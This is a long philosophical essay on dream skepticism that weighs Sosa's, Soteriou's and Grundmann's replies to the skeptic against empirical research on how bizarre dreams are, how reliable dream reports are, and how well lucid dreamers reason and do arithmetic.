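The argument that compares believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment about being awake has the same weakness. In *Dreams and Skeptics*, Sosa considers a Cartesian who argues that we should affirm the cogito because we are guaranteed to be right if we do. He objects that a dreamer can't really go through this reasoning but could dream of doing so, and things might seem exactly the same. This objection applies equally to the argument about being awake.

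### Real beliefs and the feeling of believing

Many of Sosa's critics accept for the sake of argument that dreamers have no real beliefs, but deny that this helps against dream skepticism. Windt argues that dream beliefs still feel like beliefs, so a dreamer can't tell that they aren't real. Ichikawa, who also defends a version of the imagination model, criticized Sosa in much the same way in 2008. A person who mistakes an imagined belief for a real one is deceived about their own mind, even if they believe nothing false about lions or fires.

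Sosa's advice is a little like telling someone to press the green button. The advice may be good, and a color-blind person who presses the red button hasn't followed it, but it doesn't much help someone who is wondering whether they are color-blind.

Peláez Cedrés (2024) uses cases of mental simulation to argue that we lack the immediate and transparent access to our beliefs that would protect them from skeptical scenarios. García (2009), in *Sosa's Responses to Dreaming Skepticism*, also concludes that denying dream beliefs doesn't defeat the skeptic. She allows that a dream belief might look, taste and smell like a real one.

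Hamdo develops this objection furthest. He compares two ways of imagining a trip to the mailbox. Someone who imagines it deliberately knows it isn't real and can stop at any time. In a dream, they feel the ground, hear the mailbox open and see the envelopes, with no sign that they are imagining it. They seem to accept the scene as real, whether or not philosophers would call this a belief. Hamdo thinks this feeling of believing is enough for the skeptic's argument.

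Whether this view answers the skeptic depends on what the skeptic wants to prove. Hamdo allows that Sosa may be right that dreams contain no beliefs in the sense that matters for knowledge. He calls the remaining skepticism experiential, a worry about whether we can trust how things seem to us. Someone with this worry can still know they are awake, if knowledge doesn't require ruling out every state that would feel the same.

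Ichikawa now thinks it doesn't, and says he is much more sympathetic to Sosa than he was in 2008. Sosa's evidence that he is awake is that he believes something, not that he seems to believe it. Much like Williamson, Ichikawa argues that critics make a controversial assumption about evidence when they allow Sosa only the fact that he seems to believe it. Ichikawa also applies the asymmetry reply to beliefs.

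This defense works only if the imagination model is true, and Soteriou adds that Sosa needs more than that. To compare the three options in advance, as Sosa does, I must know by reflection alone that dreamers don't have beliefs. But the model isn't obviously correct on reflection, and philosophers who have reflected on it for years disagree. So even if the model is correct, "I am awake" doesn't have the special status of the cogito for someone who hasn't established the model. Ordinary people may well know that they are awake, but hardly any of them know it because they accept a theory of dreams.

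### Soteriou on control over one's thinking

Soteriou raises another problem for Sosa. Nobody worries that they might be in dreamless sleep right now, because in dreamless sleep nothing seems to be the case. If dreamers have no conscious beliefs, they don't know what they are dreaming, and dreaming looks a lot like dreamless sleep. It would then be hard to explain why dreams seem to raise a skeptical problem when dreamless sleep doesn't.

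He therefore proposes a different version of the imagination model, though he stresses that he hasn't argued that it is true. On this version, dreamers can have some real beliefs about what they are dreaming, but they lose the ability to perform mental acts such as judging, deciding and directing their attention. They can still imagine performing these acts, but imagining an act is neither performing it nor trying and failing to perform it.

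This view is meant to explain why dreamers are fooled. When people are awake, they know what they are doing partly by doing it. A daydreamer whose thoughts have drifted can notice and take charge of them again. Someone who has lost all control over their thinking also loses the knowledge that comes with it, so they can't tell that they are only imagining.

Soteriou takes much of this from Brian O'Shaughnessy, who compared waking from a dream to the moment when a man unmasks an impostor by walking into the room. O'Shaughnessy thought that dreams only seem active, whereas a person who is awake controls their own mind, though not completely, since many of their thoughts still come unbidden.

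The resulting skeptical scenario is worse than Descartes's. Soteriou describes a kind of mental paralysis in which a person can't even try to think something through but has the illusion of doing so. The skeptic only has to show that we can't rule this out by reflection, not that dreams are actually like this.

Soteriou replies that nobody can really raise this doubt while they are paralyzed. To doubt whether I control my thinking, I must withhold assent and examine my thoughts, which requires control. Descartes noted that the mind "uses its own freedom" when it supposes that doubtful things don't exist. Soteriou concludes that anyone who questions this kind of self-knowledge is already relying on it.

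The reply seems correct about people who are really reflecting, but a paralyzed dreamer could also seem to work through it and find it convincing. Soteriou would say that this dreamer has only an illusion of the knowledge that a reflecting person has, which doesn't show that the reflecting person lacks it. That is reasonable, but it gives no further help to someone who wants to know whether they are reflecting or only seem to be.

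### Lucid dreamers and dreamers who almost notice

Lucid dreamers pose a different problem for this view, because they apparently control their thinking while asleep. Soteriou suggests that they regain a limited ability to perform mental acts. If so, having this ability shows at most that someone is either awake or dreaming lucidly.

*dreams and sensations* (2004), a blog post about an earlier paper of Ichikawa's, gives another objection based on lucid dreams. It criticizes the view that dreams feel more real than daydreams because the dreamer doesn't control them. Lucid dreamers have more control, so their dreams should feel less real, but according to the post they feel even more real. This is a problem for anyone who uses lack of control to explain how vivid dreams are. Soteriou instead uses lack of control to explain why dreamers don't know they are dreaming, and lucid dreamers, who have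 some control, do know.

He might also say that lucid dreams pose little threat to his view, since a person who knows they are dreaming isn't fooled. Dreamers who are only partly lucid are a harder case. In the dream about the hay sign, Tomasik seems to have reflected critically on whether he was dreaming, but he still believed he was awake.

In the dream about his mother's orange teeth, Tomasik correctly concluded that he was dreaming and woke himself up. Perhaps he was really reasoning, in which case people can reason while asleep before they know they are asleep. Or perhaps he only imagined reasoning. Soteriou allows that someone could remember imagined reasoning after waking and learn from it, but Tomasik apparently reached his conclusion and acted on it during the dream. If imagined reasoning can do that, it isn't clear what it lacks that real reasoning has.

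Tomasik's memory of the order of events could be wrong, but the example doesn't depend on his report. Bernhard describes a possible dream in which someone is a shaman, wonders why he can't fly, and begins to suspect that he is dreaming. The dreamer would be reasoning quite well from a belief about himself that only the dream supports, and would reach the truth without knowing who he was.

### Grundmann and the player with a winning move

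Thomas Grundmann made a more modest claim in 2002, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes. Relying on dream research, he proposed that when we notice by introspection that we can reflect critically, we have good reason to think we are awake. A good reason need not be conclusive, so a few dreamers who reflect well do not refute Grundmann's criterion, as long as such dreams are rare compared with waking reflection.

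Testing whether one can reflect critically is unusual because the test itself requires some critical reflection. A person can look carefully for stable print and find none, but a person who carefully considers whether they can reflect critically is already doing so at least a little, even if they decide that they are too tired to do it well. Anyone who really carries out the test will therefore nearly always pass. However, a dream could produce the feeling of having passed without any reflection.

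The chess trap in which White gives up the queen shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that you are playing White and see that your knight can take the pawn on e5, although this lets Black's bishop capture your queen. You feel that the move wins, and that you understand why. In a dream, you could have this feeling about any move, or about no move in particular. Someone who really understands the move can also answer questions about it:

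- What if Black uses the d-pawn to take the knight, instead of taking the queen? White's queen then takes the bishop on g4, and White is a pawn ahead.
- What if Black had moved a knight to c6 on the fourth move, instead of the g-pawn? Taking on e5 would then be a mistake, because Black's new knight could capture White's and would also protect the bishop on g4.

A player who only feels that they understand might have no answer, or might be equally sure that the move wins in both cases. So understanding differs from the feeling of it in what the player can do. If you work out both answers correctly, you have done something that a dreamer with a vague sense of triumph hasn't.

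A dreamer could also feel satisfied with a wrong answer. Windt makes this point about reasoning in general. She thinks that if I sometimes conclude in a dream that I am awake, through bad reasoning that seems good to me, I can never tell whether my beliefs rest on rational reflection. Ichikawa objects that being wrong in a dream doesn't imply that I might be wrong when I am awake. He is right, but my answers are better evidence than my feeling of understanding only if I can tell that they are correct.

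Asking more questions may help, depending on how a dreamer's judgment fails. Suppose again that a player starts with a 1 in 12 chance of dreaming, that a waking player always answers correctly and feels satisfied, and that a dreamer has an even chance of feeling satisfied with an answer. If the dreamer's satisfaction with each answer is independent of the others, they will feel satisfied with five answers in a row only 1 time in 32, and a player who feels satisfied with all five has about a 1 in 353 chance of dreaming. If a single lapse of judgment makes all five answers seem right, the chance is 1 in 23, the same as after one question.

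## Evidence on how gappy and strange dreams are

A clear view of a chessboard is better evidence that someone is awake the less often dreams contain such views. Schwitzgebel and Moore relied on what they seemed to remember of their own dreams. Dream researchers have collected other people's dream reports and counted the strange things in them.

### How researchers score strangeness

Researchers use "bizarreness" to mean dream content that is impossible, incongruous, vague or discontinuous. One way to measure it is to divide a dream report into elements, such as people, places and actions, and have judges label each one. Suppose someone reports playing chess with a dog, in a building they couldn't identify, and then suddenly being on a boat. Judges would label the dog incongruous, the building vague, and the jump to the boat discontinuous.

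Revonsuo and Salmivalli (1995), in *A Content-Analysis of Bizarre Elements in Dreams*, applied this method to dream diaries that 32 female students kept at home. They sorted the elements into 14 types. Language and cognition were the most incongruous, and the dreamer's self was the least. Places were often vague and often changed abruptly. Revonsuo and Salmivalli recommend judging strangeness against the dreamer's waking life, and comparing the number of bizarre elements with the number of similar ordinary ones.

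The result about language and cognition is relevant to proofs, which consist of both. An incongruous sentence is still a definite sentence, so if dreamed proofs are like other dreamed language and thought, they may go wrong by containing nonsensical steps as well as by having no steps.

This method can easily miss gappiness, because judges can score only what the dreamer reports. "I lost at chess" describes one ordinary event, whether or not the dream contained any moves. The building counts as vague only because the dreamer said they couldn't identify it. So dreams could score low for bizarreness and still be full of the gaps that Schwitzgebel and Moore describe.

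Which dreams score as most bizarre also depends on the scale. According to *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)*, dreams from REM sleep consistently score highest on a scale that Harvard researchers designed in 1987. That scale rates the storyline, and REM dreams are longer and more like stories. A scale that also counts hallucinations, extreme distress and dissociation suggests that dreams from sleep onset and deep sleep may be more bizarre.

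Researchers don't always count vagueness as bizarreness. In *The impact of the end of COVID confinement on pandemic dreams*, an Italian study, judges rated bizarreness and visual vividness on separate six-point scales, and vague images lowered the vividness score. The haziness of a dreamed chess game would therefore reduce only its vividness score, though the first method would count it as bizarre.

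Domhoff (2005) attributes conflicting results about unusual elements in dreams to unresolved problems of method. Domhoff (2007) nevertheless thinks the evidence shows that dreams are usually not bizarre, partly because so much of their content continues people's waking concerns.

### Dreams and wandering minds

Even if dreams are often strange, strangeness may not be unique to them. Manuela Kirberg argued in 2022 that bizarreness is a common feature of spontaneous thought, asleep or awake, and not a defect. On her view, thoughts are orderly only when something constrains them, such as a task. When people's minds wander during the day, these constraints loosen and strange combinations of thoughts appear.

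*Dreams and daydreams share unexpected patterns of bizarreness* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Kirberg and Jennifer Windt later tested the comparison. For several weeks, 21 people used a phone app to record one dream and one episode of mind wandering a day. Outside judges divided the resulting 379 reports into elements and scored them.

About half of the dream reports contained many bizarre elements, compared with a third of the mind-wandering reports. But about 8% of the elements in dreams were bizarre, compared with 9% in mind wandering. Both results can be true because the dream reports were longer. At these rates, a dream report with 50 elements would contain four bizarre ones on average, while a mind-wandering report with 20 would contain about two.

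Dreams and mind wandering differed more in the kinds of strangeness than in the amount. Discontinuity was twice as common in mind wandering as in dreams. Only dreams contained characters who combined two people's identities, or things that gradually turned into other things, such as a train becoming a car.

The study was small, and the participants slept at home, so nobody recorded which stage of sleep the dreams came from. People tend to remember dreams from late in the morning, which are especially unusual, so 8% may be too high for dreams in general.

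The results about transformation might reassure someone wondering whether they are awake. If a train turns into a car in front of you, you are probably dreaming. This holds despite the comparison with mind wandering, because a person who daydreams about such a train doesn't normally seem to see it in front of them. But the comparison does make strange *thoughts* a poor sign of dreaming, so a person whose thoughts jump from chess to boats has no reason to suspect that they are asleep.

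The absence of strangeness is harder to use as a sign of being awake. If 8% of the things in a dream are bizarre, and they occur independently, then ten things in a row will all be ordinary about 43% of the time. If a person again starts with a 1 in 12 chance of dreaming, checks ten things around them and finds nothing odd, the chance falls only to about 1 in 26, even if a dreamer would always notice an oddity. It falls less if strange elements cluster in certain dreams.

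Odd features may well cluster in some dreams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Melanie Rosen's pluralism about dreams, which allows that some aspects of dreaming are hallucinations, others imaginings and others illusions. Rosen has also questioned the assumption that bizarreness is pervasive in dreams, and thinks that many dreams resemble interacting with a stable world. If dreams vary this much, there could be a large group in which almost nothing is odd, even with an average of 8%. Those are the dreams that matter to someone sitting in an ordinary office and wondering whether they are awake.

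### What dream images look like

The sensory quality of dreams is a separate matter from how strange their content is, since an ordinary office could still look blurred in a dream. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1992 study by Rechtschaffen and Buchignani for the view that dream images may be like waking vision overall, but with less saturated colors, less background detail and less focus. In *Dreaming and the brain*, Nir and Tononi describe dreams as highly visual, in full color and rich in shapes and movement, though place, time and identity are often uncertain.

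These descriptions are compatible, since a dreamer might see a chessboard in color and have no idea what room it is in. The missing background is a gap, but Schwitzgebel needs gaps in the board itself, because that is where a chess player is looking. A hazy bookcase behind the opponent wouldn't show that the pieces have no definite positions.

Bilzer and Monzel (2025), in *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception*, asked 226 people to rate how vivid their recent dreams were in each sense, and how vividly they could imagine things while awake, from 0 (no image at all) to 10 (as vivid as real life). Sights were about equally vivid in both, while emotions were more vivid in dreams. Sounds, smells, tastes and touch were less vivid in dreams, and taste and smell differed most, by more than one standard deviation. Most of the results held up when 158 of them answered again four weeks later.

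This fits Austin's remark that dreams contain few smells, and suggests that tasting coffee is a better sign of being awake than seeing a desk. But the waking questionnaire asked people to imagine particular things, such as the sound of an ambulance siren, while the dream questionnaire asked one general question for each sense. So someone who dreamed of a meeting with nothing to eat might have rated taste at zero, even though a dreamed meal could have tasted real. The study also compared dreams with what people imagined while awake, not with what they actually saw or tasted.

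LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018), in *Smooth tracking of visual targets distinguishes lucid REM sleep dreaming and waking*, compared eye movements in dreams with those people make when watching or imagining a moving object. People's eyes can smoothly follow a slow-moving object they see, but tend to jump when they only imagine it. Seven people who often had lucid dreams slept in a laboratory and were asked to hold out a thumb in the dream, move it slowly in a circle or a line, and follow it with their eyes. Six succeeded, in 27 trials altogether, and marked the beginning and end of the task with prearranged eye signals.

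In their dreams, the participants' eyes moved much as they did when watching their real thumbs. In the circle task, the share of time spent in smooth pursuit was about 22 percentage points higher in dreams than in waking imagination, and about 25 points higher in real perception than in imagination. The difference between dreaming and perceiving wasn't statistically significant, though with so few people it could still be real. One participant also happened to dream that he was practicing the task in the laboratory, without realizing he was dreaming. His eyes followed the thumb without any jumps.

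These results are hard to reconcile with Schwitzgebel's favored theory that dream images are like those in a daydream. But they concern the motion of dream images, not their detail. Eyes can follow a plain gray dot as smoothly as a detailed thumb, so the experiment doesn't show that a dreamed chessboard would have 64 squares.

One participant also imagined the moving thumb during a lucid dream, and her eyes jumped. If she could still see the dream while she did this, then dreamers can picture one thing while seeming to see another, and Gregory's test for being awake would fail. The eye movements don't show whether she did both at once or switched between them.

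### Words and numbers that change

Schwitzgebel was reassured that the words on his page stayed the same. People who practice lucid dreaming often recommend testing whether you're dreaming by reading something, looking away and reading it again, or by checking a digital clock twice. In a dream, the text or the time will supposedly have changed. A popular explanation is that writing was invented too recently for the brain to have evolved any special capacity for it.

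Most of the support for the claim that text in dreams changes when reread seems to come from people's descriptions of their own dreams. Revonsuo and Salmivalli came closest to measuring this when they found that language was among the most incongruous elements of dreams. Their finding gives the claim some indirect support, but a strange sentence in a dream diary does not show whether the words would have changed on a second reading.

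The advice may exaggerate how often text changes in dreams. People may be more likely to report a dream in which changing text revealed that they were dreaming than one in which the text stayed the same and they remained convinced they were awake. Lucid dreamers who have read that words change may also dream of words changing because they expect them to. The sign about hay in Tomasik's dream was legible and made sense.

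Researchers could use LaBerge and colleagues' method to test whether text changes in dreams because dreamers expect it to. They could tell half of a group of lucid dreamers beforehand that text usually changes in dreams, and the other half that it usually doesn't. Each dreamer would then read a line twice while dreaming and signal with their eyes whether it was the same. If the two halves gave very different answers, the changes would come largely from expectation, and text that stayed the same would be weaker evidence of being awake for anyone who had never heard of the test.

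### Forgotten moves and missing moves

Almost all of this evidence comes from what people say after they wake up. If someone says, "I dreamed I lost at chess, but I can't tell you the moves," the dream may have contained no moves, or the person may have forgotten them. If they mention only the loss, they may also have left the moves out, as most people would when telling a friend about a real game.

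Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, argues that dream reports are often inaccurate because the waking mind turns poorly remembered, bizarre experiences into a coherent story. She accepts that people do have experiences while they sleep. In one of her examples, from the dream researcher David Foulkes, a person woken from REM sleep reported being chased and feeling no fear. Describing the same dream in the morning, the person said they had been afraid, presumably because people who are being chased usually are.

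Waking memory does this too. In an experiment by Frederic Bartlett, people who retold an unfamiliar story about ghosts tended to leave out the supernatural parts or replace them with something more familiar. Rosen expects the effect to be stronger for dreams, which people forget faster and can't check against anything.

Another of her examples is a habitual sleep talker whom researchers had hypnotized to make him talk more. While asleep, he apparently spoke of a pretty hat from India, made by a camel driver. When they woke him, he remembered only something about an old sheepherder's hat and couldn't say what it was about. This suggests that people can forget the details of a dream within moments of waking. The example isn't conclusive, because the researchers weren't sure he had said "hat", and people may say things in their sleep that don't match their dreams.

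Rosen also discusses Horton's study of 56 people. Those who rehearsed their dream reports repeated them later in much the same form, with no more detail. Those who didn't rehearse mentioned different parts of the dream at different times. So a detail missing from one report may turn up in the next, although Rosen would add that the person may have made it up in between.

If Rosen is right, people can make a dream seem less strange than it was by tidying up their report, and gappier than it was by forgetting details. The first error could help someone who relies on strangeness as a sign of dreaming, but the second is a problem for anyone who relies on gaps.

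Schwitzgebel's own research gives another reason for caution. In 1942, 70.7% of 277 college students said that they rarely or never saw colors in their dreams. When he gave the same questionnaire to 124 students in 2001, only 17.7% said so (*Do people still report dreaming in black and white*, 2003). In a 2001 draft of the paper, he writes that dream researchers in the 1940s and 1950s commonly thought dreams were mostly black and white, but that by the 1960s most were reporting plenty of color.

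He concludes that unless dreams changed, at least one of the groups was badly mistaken about a basic feature of its dreams. Dreams may have changed, since people who grew up with black-and-white films might really dream in gray. Many dreams may also leave colors unspecified, in which case both groups may have filled in the gaps with whatever seemed natural at the time when they described their dreams.

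This is a problem for the argument from chess, because if people can be wrong about whether their dreams have color, Schwitzgebel and Moore can be wrong about whether their dreamed games have moves.

### Windt's defense of dream reports

Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, thinks that general skepticism about dream reports is a mistake. She defends reports that people give under good conditions, soon after the experience, as when researchers wake them at a chosen moment in a laboratory. She argues that we should trust these reports because the best explanation of them is that people had the experiences they describe. Dream research also depends on them. Researchers in the 1950s linked dreaming to REM sleep by waking people and believing what they said, including when they said they had not been dreaming.

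The black-and-white questionnaires don't count strongly against this position, because students were answering about their dreams in general, not about one they had just woken from. But for the same reason, Windt's position gives less support to Schwitzgebel and Moore. Their impression that dreamed chess games are vague also comes from past dreams in general, so it is more like the questionnaire answers than the reports she defends.

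Windt also grants that reports are always incomplete and selective, and that a person can correctly report having had a detailed dream without remembering the details. In the extreme case, called a white dream, people are sure they dreamed but can't recall anything about it. In *Structural differences between REM and non-REM dream reports assessed by graph analysis*, researchers woke 20 people a total of 198 times. People reported white dreams after 15.7% of awakenings from N2, a stage of non-REM sleep, but only 1.9% of awakenings from REM sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some white dreams may be forgotten dreams, while others may have had no content to report.

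A prompt report is therefore good evidence for what it mentions, but weaker evidence that the dream lacked everything else. "There were pieces on the board, but they had no particular arrangement" describes the board in the dream, whereas "I lost at chess" leaves open whether the pieces were arranged.

Some features seem to be absent from dreams themselves rather than forgotten. Nir and Tononi report that damage to brain regions for seeing color or motion is associated with corresponding deficits in dreams, and that people with impaired face perception don't dream of faces. Patients who say they have stopped dreaming are also no more likely to have memory disorders than those who still dream, so forgetting probably doesn't explain their reports. These findings show that whole categories of experience can be absent from dreams, but not whether a healthy person's dream of chess includes the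 position of the knight. There is little research on such details. King (2025), in *Perceiving facial features on dream personages*, found little even on whether people see the faces of the characters in their dreams.

Whether people remember dreams badly also depends on which memories dream recall is compared with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Crespin and Rosen note in a 2025 paper that dream recall may look different beside memories of perception than beside memories of mind wandering or imagination. A weak player might also remember little except losing after a real game with five seconds per move, although every piece had a definite position throughout.

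### How to show that a chess position was missing

More reports of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose people can describe a definite position after 20% of chess dreams, and nobody makes one up after waking. If *d* is the share of chess dreams that contain a definite position, and *r* is the chance of remembering one that was there, then *d* × *r* = 0.2. The reports would be the same whether every chess dream contains a position and people remember one in five, or only one in five contains a position and people always remember it.

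Researchers would have to ask about the board during the dream to separate these possibilities. This seems feasible, since lucid dreamers can remember instructions and signal with their eyes, and some have responded to sounds from the laboratory. A lucid dreamer could find a chessboard, count the white pieces, signal the number, look away and count again. The researchers could then wake the dreamer and ask how many white pieces there were.

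If the two counts in the dream matched but the dreamer remembered no number afterward, the gap would be in memory. If the counts kept changing, the dream probably had no stable position, although the dreamer might just have counted badly. The researchers would need to compare these results with the same person's waking results, with both a real board and an imagined one.

Looking for a detail might also create it. A dream could contain no particular number of pieces until the dreamer counts them, and then contain eleven. The experiment would then find a definite position that didn't exist before the count. Asking questions that depend on one another would make it less likely that an invented position is mistaken for one that was already there. The dreamer could say which square the black king is on, then what is on each of the squares around it, and then return to the first few squares. A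 position invented one square at a time would probably contradict itself before long, unless the dreaming mind kept track of its answers. In that case the position would be definite, at least from then on.

Consistent answers would be strong evidence that dreams can contain such positions, while inconsistent answers would be evidence only against a definite position in that particular dream. Lucid dreams may also be unusually detailed, so neither result would automatically apply to dreams in which people don't know they are dreaming.

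Brain scans might eventually help with those. In 2013, Rosen wrote that no technique could identify the specifics of a dream from brain activity. Bilzer and Monzel describe a study in which researchers trained machine-learning models on people's brain activity while they looked at images, then used the models to identify what similar activity represented in dreams. But detecting that a dream contains a chessboard is much easier than detecting where the knight is. The researchers also confirmed the models' accuracy by asking the dreamers what they had seen.

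## Evidence on how well dreamers reason

Even a dream that contained every move of a chess game would be no help to a dreamer who couldn't tell whether a square was guarded. So it also matters how well people think in dreams. At least three abilities are involved, and a dreamer might lose one and keep the others:

- doing a single step correctly, such as seeing that a knight on e5 guards f7
- keeping track of many steps, such as remembering which of the squares around the king one has already checked
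- noticing an absurdity, such as that one's opponent is a dog

A mathematician who wants to know whether her proof is any good needs all three.

### Sums during REM sleep

*The new science of sleep* explains that lucid dreamers can signal with their eyes because the paralysis of REM sleep spares the eye muscles. When someone deliberately looks left and right in a dream, their real eyes also move, and electrodes can record the movement. In one check on this method, lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signaled that they were about to clench a hand in the dream, and their brain activity resembled the activity produced by actually clenching it.

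Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, used such signals to get answers to questions. Laboratories in the United States, Germany, France and the Netherlands tested 36 people. Most of the questions were sums with small answers. The researchers spoke them aloud or sent them in Morse code as tones or flashes of light, and most sleepers gave their answers as a number of left-right eye movements. The French participant, a man with narcolepsy, tensed facial muscles instead and had other tasks, such as counting taps on his hand. Participants had practiced beforehand but didn't know the questions in advance.

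One American, who had previously had only two lucid dreams, was dreaming that he was inside his favorite video game when the researchers asked him what 8 minus 6 was. Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice. They asked again, and he gave the same answer.

The main results cover 158 questions, all put to people who had just signaled that they were lucid. Ninety-three of these were sums:

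| Response | All questions | Sums only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29 (18.4%) | 8 (8.6%) |
| Wrong | 5 (3.2%) | 3 (3.2%) |
| Unclear | 28 (17.7%) | 8 (8.6%) |
| None | 96 (60.8%) | 74 (79.6%) |

Six people gave all the correct answers, and the man with narcolepsy gave 21 of the 29.

Luck is unlikely to explain the correct answers to the sums. Each sum had at least four possible answers, so someone guessing would get eight or more out of eleven right less than once in 800 tries. Two of the eight correct answers apparently came from the American, who later recalled answering "2" to every sum he heard. If his repeated answer counts only once, the chance is still only about 1 in 285.

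These dreamers' skill at arithmetic is harder to judge. They got the right answer to 73% of the sums they answered clearly, but to 9% of all the sums they were given. Some who didn't answer may have been unable to work out the sum, but others may not have heard or understood the question. One German participant saw the brightness of the clouds changing in his dream and recognized this as a sum in Morse code, but it went by too fast for him to read.

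Critics might also doubt that these people were fully asleep. Three independent experts, who didn't know when the researchers had asked questions, all scored the recordings as REM sleep for 26 of the 29 correct answers. Konkoly and colleagues acknowledge that part of the brain could be in REM sleep while another part is not, which standard scoring would miss.

The researchers left the most interesting answer for dream skepticism out of the 158 because the sleeper wasn't lucid. This person dreamed of lying in bed in the sleep laboratory with sums to solve, which was true. In the dream, the lamp seemed to have been beeping for some time, although the real lamp doesn't beep. The sleeper concentrated, got the answer 3, and signaled it correctly, without realizing that it was a dream. Anyone who took the ability to calculate as a sign of being awake would have wrongly concluded that they were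 awake.

One sleeper was asked 5 minus 2 but later remembered the question as 6 minus 3. Another participant answered "4 minus 0" and remembered it as "4 plus 0". Both remembered sums have the same answer as the originals, so perhaps the participants remembered the answer and reconstructed the question. This does no harm with a single sum, but in a proof, a person who swaps one premise for another may or may not notice that the next step no longer follows.

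### Sums for dream characters

Lucid dreamers can also give arithmetic problems to the people in their dreams. Stumbrys, Erlacher and Schmidt (2011), in *Lucid dream mathematics*, had twelve experienced lucid dreamers do this at home and write down the replies when they woke. The questions were mostly very easy, such as 3 + 4 or 15 ÷ 3. Of the 47 responses, 13 were right, 20 were wrong and 5 were partly right, for example "8 or 9" for 5 + 4. In the other nine, the characters gave no valid answer. One looked irritated and said "Gray zone", and two ran away, one of whom started to cry.

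The characters did better at multiplication and division (11 right, 7 wrong) than at addition and subtraction (2 right, 12 wrong). Different people asked the two kinds of question, so this may be a coincidence. Stumbrys and colleagues also suggest that the characters may have answered the multiplication and division questions, which look harder, from memorized tables, which would mean those answers took less reasoning than the addition and subtraction.

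It's unclear whose arithmetic this tests. The dreamer's brain presumably produces the character, but either can get an answer right when the other gets it wrong. One man asked his dreamed brother for 15 ÷ 3. The brother said 5, while the man was thinking 3. This is a small version of what Schwitzgebel looked for in his experiment with prime numbers, but it happened in a dream. So a person can't conclude that they are awake from receiving a correct answer they didn't think of.

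Two other reports are closer to delusive credulity. Throughout one participant's dream, 8 was worth as much as 10, so 8 + 2 seemed to be 12. Another participant asked a woman for 18 − 6, and she refused to answer, as if the question were very private. The dreamer concluded that the results of calculations are personal property and not objective, and felt sure of having learned something important.

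Both of these people knew that they were dreaming, which was the largest oddity in their situation, yet they still accepted that 8 is as much as 10 or that arithmetic is a private matter. The sleeper with the beeping lamp got the sum right but didn't realize it was a dream. So the ability to calculate correctly and the ability to notice that something is wrong can each fail while the other works, and passing a test of one is little evidence about the other.

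These are only anecdotes from a small study, and nobody recorded the participants' sleep. In 8 of the 18 reports, the participants failed to ask the two sums they were supposed to start with, which is some evidence about how well lucid dreamers follow a plan.

### Long calculations

None of this evidence shows whether dreamers can keep track of many steps, which matters most for proofs. Someone who is fairly good at single steps can still be very bad at long arguments. If they get each step right 73% of the time and the errors are independent, they will get ten steps in a row right only about 4% of the time. At 99% per step, they will get through ten steps 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

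Losing one's place in a calculation is a different problem from getting a step wrong. Stumbrys and colleagues propose trying sums like 24 + 38, which require holding one part of the answer in mind while working out the other. Researchers could also give a lucid dreamer a series of small changes to a running total, such as "add 2" and then "take away 1". In one version the dreamer would signal the total after every change, and in another only at the end. A dreamer who did well in the first version and badly in the second could probably do the steps but not keep track of them.

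### Thinking within a dream and about it

A dreamer can think sensibly about how to win a race without asking why they are in one. David Kahn and J. Allan Hobson tried to separate these two kinds of thinking in 2005, and Kahn returns to their data in *Reactions to Dream Content* (2019). They collected 178 dream reports from 26 people, mostly students. On waking, participants said whether they would have thought the same way if the dreamed event had happened while they were awake, and whether they would have thought the same about the fact that it was happening at all.

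On average, the answer to the first question was "the same" 59% of the time and "different" 33%. The answer to the second was "the same" 39% of the time and "different" 55%. One man dreamed that he was annoyed with a woman for taking too long to climb a ladder to a hatch, the entrance to a restaurant. He said he would have been just as annoyed awake, but would also have noticed that people don't usually enter restaurants that way.

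This supports the idea that dreamers are worse at noticing absurdities than at dealing with them, but it is weak evidence that they reason well. The participants were judging from memory how they would have thought in situations that mostly never arise. When Kahn reread their comments, he found that nearly all described emotional reactions. Being annoyed at a slow climber isn't an inference, and a person could have the same emotional reactions in a dream as when awake and still be unable to add two numbers.

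Kahan and LaBerge (2011), in *Dreaming and waking*, compared reports from late-night REM sleep with reports from waking life. They found the two surprisingly similar in cognitive and sensory qualities, but markedly different in how well people were oriented to reality and how logically events were organized. They cite similar findings by Kozmová and Wolman, who looked for rational thought in dream reports. Kahan, LaBerge and colleagues (1997), in *Similarities and differences between dreaming and waking cognition*, found that people reported similar attention and inner commentary in dreams and waking life, but different ways of making choices and reflecting on events. None of the kinds of thinking they measured was rare in dreams, even for people with no practice in observing their dreams.

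These studies suggest that the popular idea that people hardly think in dreams is wrong, but they didn't check whether the thinking was correct. A dreamer who spent ten minutes on a proof without lemmas could truthfully report close attention and a lively inner commentary.

### Taking puzzles to bed

Puzzles with known answers avoid this problem. In the 1970s, the sleep researcher William Dement gave 500 students brainteasers to think about before sleep. *The "Committee of Sleep"* (Barrett, 1993) reports that the students made 1,148 attempts. Eighty-seven dreams dealt with a problem without solving it, and seven students reported dreams that solved one, a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt.

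One of the brainteasers asked what word the letters HIJKLMNO represent. The answer is "water", because the letters run from H to O, which sounds like H₂O. One student had several dreams involving water but guessed "alphabet". Some part of the student's mind may have found the answer without the student recognizing it. But water is common in dreams, and it is easy to see a hint in a dream when you already know the answer.

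The psychiatrist Morton Schatzman published similar puzzles in *New Scientist* in the 1980s. One was to make four triangles with six matches, which is possible only if the matches form a pyramid. About a dozen readers dreamed the solution. Stumbrys and Daniels (2010) point out in *Creative problem solving in lucid dreams* that nobody knows how many readers tried, so we can't tell from this how often people solve puzzles in dreams.

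Barrett asked 76 students to choose their own problems and try to dream about them every night for a week. About half had a dream on the topic, and 34% thought a dream had given them a solution, though two judges put the figure at 25%. Most of the problems were personal, such as which job to train for, and had no answer that anyone could check. Only four students chose academic problems, and none of them dreamed a solution.

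The feeling of having solved a problem wasn't always reliable. One woman who was unsure whether to marry her boyfriend dreamed of a happy wedding reception and took this as the solution. Several nights later she dreamed of begging people not to make her marry him.

Barrett also noticed that the dreamers seldom worked anything out. A student whose furniture wouldn't fit into a new apartment dreamed of coming home to find everything arranged, with a chest of drawers in the living room. The student didn't remember moving it. When awake, the student tried the chest there, and it fit. A dream can therefore have a gap where the reasoning would be and still contain a good solution.

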